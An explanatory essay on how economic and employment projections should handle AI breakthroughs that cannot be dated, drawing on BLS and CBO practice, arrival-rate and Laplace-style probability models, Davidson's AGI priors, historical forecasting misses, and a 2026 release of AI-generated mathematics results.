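# How economic projections should treat AI breakthroughs that have no date

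## What a projection promises and what counts as a breakthrough

An economic projection describes what would happen to output, jobs, prices or public debt under a list of assumptions. Governments use projections to plan budgets, and jobseekers and career counsellors use them to judge which occupations will be hiring. The best-known official projections cover about the next ten years.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a study of artificial intelligence (AI) and employment, dates the breakthrough of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to November 2012 and the arrival of ChatGPT to November 2022. Anyone who published a ten-year projection in November 2012 took a position on everything that happened in AI between those dates, even if only by not mentioning it. One common rule for projections is "do not assume a breakthrough". Whether it is a good rule depends on what a projection promises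 and what counts as a breakthrough, and people use both "projection" and "breakthrough" loosely.

### Projections, forecasts, central cases and scenarios

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projects American employment by occupation, distinguishes projections from forecasts by their purpose. A projection works out long-term trends from a set of assumptions, while a forecast is meant to predict actual outcomes. The bureau assumes no major new wars, no pandemics, an economy near full employment, and a pace of technological change "consistent with past experience". If a pandemic comes, the projection has not failed in the way a forecast would have, because one of its assumptions did not hold. The technical note to BLS's *Employment Projections* for 2025–2035 states that the figures are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be".

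Other bodies distinguish projections from forecasts differently. *Forecasts and projections*, guidance from Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, says that projections extend past trends and ignore planned policy changes, while forecasts include them. *Prediction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, says that a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it the most likely outcome. Published projections tend to become forecasts in this way, as people repeat the number without the assumptions given in the technical note.

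For technology, the most useful of these is the BLS distinction between a projection, which describes what would happen under listed assumptions, and a forecast, which describes what its author expects to happen.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget figures for the US Congress, combines a conditional projection with a forecast. CBO (2026) assumes that current law will stand and then aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes". The published path is therefore conditional on current law, but it is a forecast of nearly everything else, including technology. Unlike BLS, CBO could not defend a badly wrong productivity figure by saying that it was only a projection.

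A single published path of this kind is a central case, or baseline. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The range around such a path can be wide. CBO sees about a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. After those twelve years, nominal GDP would be about a third larger at the top of that range than at the bottom.

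A scenario is an alternative path that starts from different assumptions, and it may or may not have a probability attached. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* works out four scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. None of them changes the central case. A forecaster can handle an AI breakthrough in the same way, as a separate path beside the central case.

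### Potential output, productivity and the wait for diffusion

Booms and recessions matter less over ten years than over two, so long projections rely on potential output, the most an economy can sustainably produce. CBO estimates it mainly from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock (buildings, machines, software), and total factor productivity, or TFP (Betz, 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). TFP is output relative to the labour and capital used, so a firm that produces 1 percent more with the same staff and machines has raised its TFP by 1 percent. Technology enters a projection mostly through TFP, though a boom in data centres also adds to the capital stock and can do so before productivity improves.

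An AI system may be able to do something for years before that shows up in TFP. A capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that yet. Diffusion is the later spread of the technology through firms and households. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the two as separate factors in its discussion of jobs, because cost, institutional friction, and the work of fitting new systems to old ones can all slow adoption even while capabilities advance quickly.

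*AI and the Two Margins of Work* puts dates on the wait. It divides the history of a general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, finds uses across the whole economy) into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For AI these are AlexNet, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, and ChatGPT. The lag from breakthrough to product has shortened from fourteen years for electricity to six for computing and for AI. The lag from product to standard has stayed at about four. The choice of milestones does some of the work: anyone who counts ChatGPT as the first usable product gets a first lag of ten years for AI. Uptake since then has been quick by most historical standards. In years five and six, 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI, a share that home computers reached only in year 22 and electric service in year 26, though the internet got there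 in year five. (The AI figure counts adults and the others count households, so the comparison is rough.)

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, warns against equating rapid adoption with an immediate change in productivity, since firms must first discover uses for the technology, invest in whatever has to accompany it, and reorganise production. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the serious counterargument that slow-spreading technologies of the past may be poor precedents for systems that can speed up their own adoption. It weighs this against constraints that apply however capable the systems become, such as regulatory approval and legal liability, and finds the current evidence mixed.

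A ten-year projection depends on both when a capability arrives and when growth responds to it. A capability that arrives in year 8 may barely change the decade's figures. A good part of AI's contribution to growth over the decade could come from systems that already exist.

### What counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough is a technical advance that either makes possible something existing methods could not do or breaks a measured trend. The second criterion is included because a rate of improvement can be measured, while people may disagree afterward about what existing methods could have done.

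A trend break is a lasting change in that rate. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for how large the change must be in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra judges that the company has already crossed the threshold. The separation of rate from cause is worth keeping, because a change in the rate does not show what caused it.

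The choice of trend also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, showed little sign of this acceleration. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, yet GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, accounts for a large part of that difference. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed one of the larger advances of the period.

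The loss figures then broke trend. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This looks like a breakthrough under the second half of the definition but may not be one under the first. A forum post by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that but grants that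 the test set was small. Nine months of data also cannot settle whether the new rate will last, which is what matters for a projection.

### Advances with a date and advances without one

Some future advances have expected dates. A data centre under construction has a site, a contractor and a planned power connection. It may open a year late, but a forecaster can estimate the opening year and the likely delay. Chips on a published roadmap are similar. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, and Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects companies to have installed only a fraction of the eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029. A projection can include this two-year gap between the announced date and the date that matters for the economy.

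Budget forecasters already treat legislation this way. Betz gives the example of the federal deduction for state and local taxes, whose cap is up to $40,000 in 2025 and $10,000 after 2029. CBO includes the drop in its baseline because the statute sets its date.

A training method that nobody has found has no such schedule. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, which gives an earliest date but no latest one. An advance is undated if no method for it is known or no evidence fixes when it will arrive. A forecaster can still give it an arrival rate, the chance per year that it comes if it has not come yet, but has no basis for assigning it to a particular year such as 2031. An undated advance can still be likely, since a person may be nearly sure that researchers will eventually find a better training method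 and have no idea whether that will happen next spring or in the 2040s.

### Why the date matters

If a breakthrough raises an economy's growth from 2 percent a year to 3 percent partway through a ten-year period, the gain in the economy's final size over the no-breakthrough path is (1.03 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of years at the higher rate. The gain is 5.0 percent if faster growth starts in year 6 (n = 5) and 2.0 percent if it starts in year 9 (n = 2).

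| Growth rises to 3% in | Output in year 10 (start = 100) | Gain over no breakthrough | Extra output summed over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 121.9 | – | – |
| year 9 | 124.3 | 2.0% | 3.6 |
| year 6 | 128.0 | 5.0% | 17.7 |

The last column matters most for public debt, because debt accumulates. A three-year delay removes 60 percent of the gain in final output and about 80 percent of the cumulative extra output. A forecaster who correctly predicts the breakthrough and its size, but places it in year 6 instead of year 9, could therefore project final output 3 percent too high.

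The year in the table is the year growth rises, which need not be the year of the discovery. A method that researchers find in year 6 and firms need three years to put to use belongs in the year 9 row. (The example is also generous in letting growth jump by a full point overnight.)

### Three readings of "do not assume a breakthrough"

People mean at least three things by the rule. The mildest is that the breakthrough should be left out of the central case and dealt with somewhere else. BLS comes close to this in its technical note. It accepts that AI may raise the future rate of technological progress, but keeps to historical patterns because any adjustment would be "highly speculative" without data on which industries would gain.

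A much stronger reading is that the breakthrough has zero probability. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the year 6 breakthrough happens and a 70 percent chance that none does. The middle outcome is still the 2 percent path, so that path remains the central case. But average output across both possibilities is 1.5 percent higher than on that path, and anyone who sets the chance to zero leaves out that 1.5 percent. If the chance were above one half, the middle outcome would include the breakthrough, and a path without it would no longer be a central case in CBO's sense.

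Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a related split among people who doubt that AI will transform society. What they call weak sceptics make long-range predictions but expect less change than enthusiasts do. Strong sceptics hold that nobody can meaningfully predict technology that far ahead, or that such predictions shouldn't be given priority. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they place near the strong end, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Being unable to predict a breakthrough is a reason to leave it out of the central case, but not to assign it zero probability.

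The third reading freezes AI at today's level. In a mild version, the systems stop improving but firms keep adopting them; in a severe version, adoption stops too. CBO (2026) does not use the severe version, since its ten-year outlook includes faster productivity growth as generative AI spreads. If 0.2 percentage points of the 2 percent growth rate came from wider use and steady improvement of AI, a severe freeze would put projected output in year 10 at 119.5 instead of 121.9. That understatement is about as large as the one from missing the year 9 breakthrough, and it would occur even if no breakthrough came.

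Only the first reading is the rule under test. The three readings are easy to confuse, and the confusion helps both critics and defenders. Critics can point to how much AI models have improved since 2023, which is a good argument against freezing but not against the first reading. Defenders who say that nobody can date the next new method have justified the first reading, but they often continue as if they had also justified the second. This mistake is easy to make with published tables, because they give one number per year for the central case and have no column for what the forecaster left out.

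## Why a breakthrough can be given a probability but not a date

To state the probability of a breakthrough, a forecaster needs only an estimate of how often discoveries come. Forecasters who leave undated advances out of the central case usually say that nobody can predict what science will discover. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the strictest version of this defence in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it still allows an estimate of how often discoveries come.

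### Popper's argument

Popper condensed the argument to five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines one at a time:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to set beside theoretical physics.
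5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

Few people would dispute step 1. McDonough's example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. The argument depends mainly on step 2, and Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

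McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land, and in effect he assumed that farming technology would stay at the level of his own day.

Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and said that his argument applies only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the outcome. It therefore applies to a ten-year forecast of productivity, but not to a conditional projection like those of the BLS, which states its assumption about technology. McDonough, explaining Popper's view, thinks we might predict the effect of a precisely specified economic stimulus over the next few years, but not ten years ahead.

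### Knowing what and knowing how often

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that nobody can correctly predict what people will come to accept. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

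This objection seems logically sound, though the essay's author also expects unforeseen discoveries to keep changing history. A weaker objection mentioned in the essay is more useful to forecasters. Some people at the start of the twentieth century correctly predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took this position on machine intelligence in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought the eventual transformation was more certain than the technical process that would bring it about, which he said nobody could yet predict.

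Estimating a rate requires even less knowledge than predicting television does. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses data from the research group AI Impacts on how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. We can calculate that figure, and say that 170 such conjectures should yield about one solution a year, without knowing any of the future proofs.

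Popper could fairly have replied that a count of past discoveries is a guide to future ones only if the means of making discoveries stay roughly the same, and that a new means of discovery is itself a discovery.

### A constant arrival rate

The simplest model gives an advance a constant arrival rate h, so that in any short stretch of time dt, if it has not come yet, it comes with probability h × dt. Divide t years into n equal pieces. The chance that nothing arrives in any of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the pieces shrink. The chance that the advance has arrived by year t is therefore

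1 − e^(−ht)

With h = 0.1, the average wait is ten years, but the chance of arrival within ten years is 63 percent, because a few very long waits pull the average up. The median wait is ln 2 ÷ h, or 6.9 years. The 80 percent range, which leaves out the shortest and longest tenths of waits, is 1.1 to 23 years.

With a range that wide, even someone who knows the rate exactly cannot say whether the advance will come next year or in two decades, which is what "no date" means in practice. The most likely single year is always the next one, at 9.5 percent. Year 6 has a 5.8 percent chance, so a forecaster who picks it will be wrong about 94 percent of the time. If five years pass without the advance, and the rate really is 0.1, the median remaining wait is still 6.9 years.

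Many advances need more than one missing piece. If an advance needs two in sequence, each arriving at the same rate h, the probability that neither has arrived by year t is e^(−ht), and the probability that only the first has arrived is ht × e^(−ht). The probability that both have arrived is therefore 1 − e^(−ht)(1 + ht).

| Arrival rate h | Chance within 10 years | Median wait (years) | 80% range (years) | Chance within 10 years if two are needed in sequence |
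|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 34.7 | 5.3 to 115 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 13.9 | 2.1 to 46 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 6.9 | 1.1 to 23 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.5 | 0.5 to 11.5 | 59% |

At h = 0.1, if a breakthrough needs a second advance that can begin only after the first, its ten-year chance falls from 63 percent to 26. If researchers could work on both advances at once, the chance would be 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 percent, so it depends on whether the advances must come in sequence as well as on how many are needed. The chance of completing two advances in sequence is also much more sensitive to the rate. Halving h from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the chance from 63 percent to 39 for one advance, and from 26 percent to 9 for two in sequence.

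The wait for diffusion has a similar effect. Suppose that a discovery with h = 0.1 raises growth from 2 percent to 3, but only three years after it is made. The chance that growth rises within the decade is 1 − e^(−0.7), or 50 percent. If the discovery comes at its median date, almost no time is left for faster growth, so median output in year 10 is practically the same as without a breakthrough, though average output is about 2 percent higher. A breakthrough that will probably happen within ten years can therefore leave the median projection almost unchanged.

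### Choosing a rate with no past successes

All of this assumes that h is known. For an advance that has never happened, the natural estimate of h is past successes divided by past trials, which is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the reverse problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + m + 1).

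Under this rule the estimate falls as failures mount, whereas in the constant-rate model it stays the same. Laplace treated the rate as unknown and began by assuming that every possible chance per trial, from 0 to 1, was equally likely, so each failure is evidence for the lower values. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 52 percent. If ten years pass without a breakthrough, the low rate becomes about six times as likely as the high one, and the chance for the next ten years drops to 28 percent.

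Davidson first applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Nobody had built AGI in the 64 years to 2020, so the rule gives a probability of 1/66 that it arrives in the next year and 20 percent that it arrives in the sixteen years to 2036.

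He then rejected the calculation. Under the same rule, the people at Dartmouth would have had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance of building it within ten years. The answer also depends on the length chosen for a trial, which should not affect it. The ten-year figure is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials.

Davidson's repair keeps the arithmetic and opens up its inputs. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the four of them with diagrams:

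- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate
- the starting date, before which failure tells us little
- the definition of a trial, which could be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computing power

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability was 1/300, so 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4 percent instead of 20 percent.

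The choice of 1/300 matters more than anything else, and he openly acknowledged that its basis is weak. He looked at several classes of comparable events. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, he considered values from 1/3000 to 1/50. He took a ceiling of 1/130 from developments that transformed work and society. Mathematical conjectures gave 1/170, and he thought them the least relevant class even though they had the best data.

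The starting date matters a lot under Laplace's rule. Counting from 1800 gives 7 percent by 2036, and counting from 2000 gives 43. Davidson's table shows that a lower first-trial probability tames this dependence:

| Counting from | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
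| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around 2000, the first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to write reasoning down in symbols around 1650. The 5000 BC date reflects the view that people have always been trying to automate their work. It makes AGI look almost impossible, but only because the model counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the estimate for a first-trial probability of 1/100 went back up to 5 percent.

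A commenter on the forum copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That complaint is fair for any single year of research. Davidson partly avoids it by setting the probability over a longer span, for instance 10 percent in the first twenty years of effort, so that the length of a trial no longer matters. The complaint still applies to AGI, because people disagree about what would count as success.

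A more serious limitation, which Davidson built in on purpose, is that his method uses the fact that AGI had not arrived but ignores all evidence of how close it was. His overall estimate from 2021, an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI systems can do. A starting point may be all anyone has for an obscure advance with no track record, but forecasters have to update it for an advance that laboratories are visibly approaching, and the update may easily matter more than the starting point.

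### Predictions that missed in both directions

Experts have been wrong about timing by large margins. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an essay on the difficulty of predicting when advanced AI will arrive, Wilbur Wright despondently predicted in 1901 that powered flight would take a thousand years. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that it would take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later.

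The timing of atomic energy was also hard to predict. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and that same month Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard was the first to see what was coming, but when he helped warn the US government about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

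The best-known miss in the other direction comes from AI. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Fisher and Severini recount an even bolder prediction from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams reasoned from the doubling of coal output that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

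The arrival-rate model helps distinguish bad luck from a wrong rate. If Simon and Newell meant an even chance within ten years, h was about 0.07, and the probability of waiting 39 years or more was about 7 percent, which is unlucky but not absurd. An average wait of a million years, by contrast, implies about one chance in five million that flight would arrive within 69 days. Luck cannot account for that, so the newspaper's rate was wrong.

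People remember these cases because the misses were so large. They show how far off a confident date can be, but scored records of many forecasts are the proper evidence of how often that happens.

### Ripe ingredients and rising effort

The history of discovery suggests that the chance of an advance changes over time, whereas the constant-rate model assumes it is the same every year. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, often at nearly the same time. If advances came at random at a constant rate, such coincidences should be rare. For two teams working separately, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that the second succeeds within a month of the first is less than 1 percent. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once the things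 it depends on exist, and that several people can then reach it.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes how both companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The contest takes place once a year, so neither company could have shown that result in any other month that year. The coincidence is that both succeeded in the same year. If each had an independent rate of success of 0.1 a year, then once one had succeeded, the chance of the other doing so in the same year would be around 10 percent. This fits the idea that both companies were working with similar ingredients, but it is weaker evidence than the shared month suggests.

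If readiness matters, h is close to zero until the ingredients exist and then jumps. Suppose it jumps to 0.5. The median wait is then 1.4 years, and the 80 percent range runs from 0.2 to 4.6 years, which is narrow enough to serve almost as a date. So if the objection is correct, forecasters can watch for the ingredients. But people tend to recognise the full list only afterwards. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that could sustain one, and he could not have predicted when nuclear fission would be discovered, which happened at the end of 1938.

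In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider computing power for AI fairly predictable, since the amount used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. They find it much harder to predict what capabilities that power will produce. They also report that algorithms have improved largely through many small changes, rather than through a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

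That last finding limits the rule about breakthroughs, because much progress is fairly regular in total even when the individual discoveries can't be dated. If a hundred small, independent improvements are expected over some period, the actual number will typically be within about ten of that, so a forecaster can project the total without predicting any of them individually. If only one large improvement is expected on average, there is a 37 percent chance that none comes at all.

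Growth in research effort is the other reason to doubt a constant rate. More researchers and more computing power should bring more discoveries per year, and both have been growing fast in AI. When h changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces ht in the formula. If h stays at 0.02, an advance has an 18 percent chance of coming within ten years. If h starts at 0.02 and doubles every five years, the chance is 35 percent. If it doubles every two years, the chance is 83 percent, and a forecaster who estimated the starting rate perfectly but missed the growth in effort would greatly underestimate it.

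Davidson allowed for this by defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in either the total research done so far or the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of as a calendar year. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with research and 15 percent with computing power. Counting in percentages also builds in diminishing returns, because each further 1 percent takes more work than the last. Without some assumption of diminishing returns, rapidly growing effort would make almost any advance look imminent. How steeply returns should diminish is an open question, and in a field with fast-growing budgets the answer can affect the estimate more than the choice of starting date does.

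### The mathematics release of October 2026

Both objections change the rate for a single advance. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 undermines a different assumption, that separate advances arrive independently. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and a result took on average about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for its longer answers.

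*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The results cover 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They also include at least three that the paper rates at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which hardly changes the count.

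At the old base rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians worldwide would solve about 24 of 4,000 open problems a year. Full solutions to 63 percent of 372 problems come to about 234, or roughly ten years' worth. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts based its rate on notable conjectures, and the 4,000 may include easier or newer problems. The solutions also share a date partly because OpenAI chose to publish them all on one day. But even if the true base rate were several times higher, no model in which solutions arrive independently would produce a batch like this from one source.

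An earlier batch had appeared in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography, all from an internal version of the company's Astra model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices for a smaller model.

The solutions had a common cause, a single tool that could attempt all of these problems. Before it arrived, each problem had its own small chance of being solved by a human mathematician in a given year, and those chances were more or less independent. A forecaster who had estimated a sensible yearly chance for each problem and multiplied them together would have called the outcome practically impossible.

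A small calculation shows how much depends on whether advances are independent. Suppose twenty possible advances each have a 10 percent chance of arriving within the decade. In one case, they are independent. In the other, they all depend on a single tool, which has a 20 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, gives each advance a 50 percent chance.

| | Independent advances | Advances that share a tool |
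|---|---|---|
| Chance of each advance | 10% | 10% |
| Average number that arrive | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none arrives | 12% | 80% |
| Chance that ten or more arrive | less than 0.001% | 12% |

Each advance has the same 10 percent chance whether the advances are independent or depend on a shared tool, so checking the forecasts one by one would not distinguish the two cases. For a projection, though, they are very different. With a shared tool, the most likely outcome for a decade is that no advances arrive, so leaving them out of the central case is more accurate than it would be if they were independent. But there is also a real possibility that half of them arrive in the same decade, which a central case does not show. Forecasters do better to assign the arrival rate to the tool and then estimate what the tool would deliver.

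The second question is also hard, because a success rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen. The model made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Even the tool's owner cannot assume that the rate on one set of problems will hold for the next.

Outsiders also may not know that the tool exists. According to Constantin, the same unreleased model had already produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, before the October release, and that proof had come out only the month before. In September, an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Publishing those details would help forecasters, because an arrival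 rate that depends on a private model can rise a long way before anyone outside the company has a reason to revise their estimate of it.

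## How official forecasters treat technology that does not yet exist

Official forecasters publish on a fixed timetable, even if a laboratory is holding back a model that would change their numbers. BLS assumes that progress will continue at its historical pace. CBO adds a small allowance for the spread of generative AI. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which prepares the forecasts behind the UK government's budgets, sets a trend rate of productivity growth and has sometimes left it almost unchanged for years. BLS and the OBR have done this long enough for us to check some of their choices against what happened, and they have erred in both directions.

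### Progress in line with history

BLS projects employment in about 800 occupations and 300 industries, assuming that technology will progress as it has in the past. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a BLS factsheet last updated in August 2026, states that this assumption "has generally proven strong", partly because employers and workers need time to fit a new technology into their work.

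A forecast that assumes technology will progress at its historical rate already assumes some breakthroughs. Extending the trend of the past few decades, for example, carries forward the average effect of the personal computer and the internet. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived only now and then. If that pattern holds, the trend already allows for an ordinary flow of breakthroughs. An extra allowance for AI makes sense only if AI will do more than earlier technologies did, or if it adds to the usual flow instead of replacing part of it.

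BLS does not add an extra allowance because it lacks industry data. Its method assumes full employment, so if AI raised productivity by an additional 10 percent in every industry, projected output would rise but the employment figures would stay the same. Those figures would change only if some industries gained more than others, and the missing data would show whether they did.

Even with such data, the effect on jobs would be hard to work out. A firm that needs fewer hours per unit may lower its price and sell more units. BLS expects something like this in software, as Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain. They describe how the bureau adjusts individual occupations when its research gives a clear expectation of what a technology will do. These are some of its projections for 2023 to 2033, which rest on what BLS knew in June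 2024:

| Occupation | Projected change in jobs | How BLS expects AI to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Developers produce more, but demand for software grows too |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | Automated advisers compete mostly for younger clients |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Modest productivity gains against strong demand |
| All occupations | +4.0% | – |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | The strongest effect among legal occupations |
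| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | Software estimates payouts from photographs of the damage |
| Auto damage appraisers | −9.2% | The same kind of software assesses vehicles |

BLS raises or lowers particular lines of its projections table to account for AI, as long as the systems exist and someone can roughly estimate their effect on demand for labour.

BLS acknowledges in its technical note that if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past, historical relationships would probably not hold and its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It does not estimate how likely this is. A career counsellor who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of such an acceleration should read the tables as projections that apply only if it does not happen.

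The tables also could not show AI putting millions of people out of work for good, however fast the technology progressed. BLS ties the number of jobs to the projected labour force and does not project an overall shortage or surplus of workers, so its method would count those people in other occupations.

### Cameras, trucks and the size of the changes

Machovec and colleagues recount two earlier decisions, one to include a new technology and one to leave it out. In the early 2000s digital cameras were about to displace film, but employment of photographic process workers, who developed and printed film, had not yet begun to fall. Extrapolating from past employment would have missed the coming decline. Because the cameras were already on sale and it was clear how they would replace film, BLS adjusted its model and projected that employment in the occupation would fall 23.6 percent from 2004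 to 2014.

Employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS was right to depart from the historical data, but the actual decline was still almost three times as steep as it projected. By 2023, only 9,200 of these jobs were left.

In the 2010s, many people speculated that self-driving trucks would soon replace truck drivers. In this case BLS made no adjustment, because it judged that regulation and public safety concerns would prevent any effect in the short to medium term. Employment of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. When Machovec and colleagues wrote in early 2025, self-driving trucks had had no meaningful effect on jobs.

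Leaving driverless trucks out of the central case was a good call, but one such success is weak evidence for the rule. A forecaster who gave the trucks a 30 percent chance of cutting employment within the decade would also have left them out, and would have been right seven times in ten. Readers therefore cannot tell from the outcome whether a forecaster thought the chance was 30 percent or zero.

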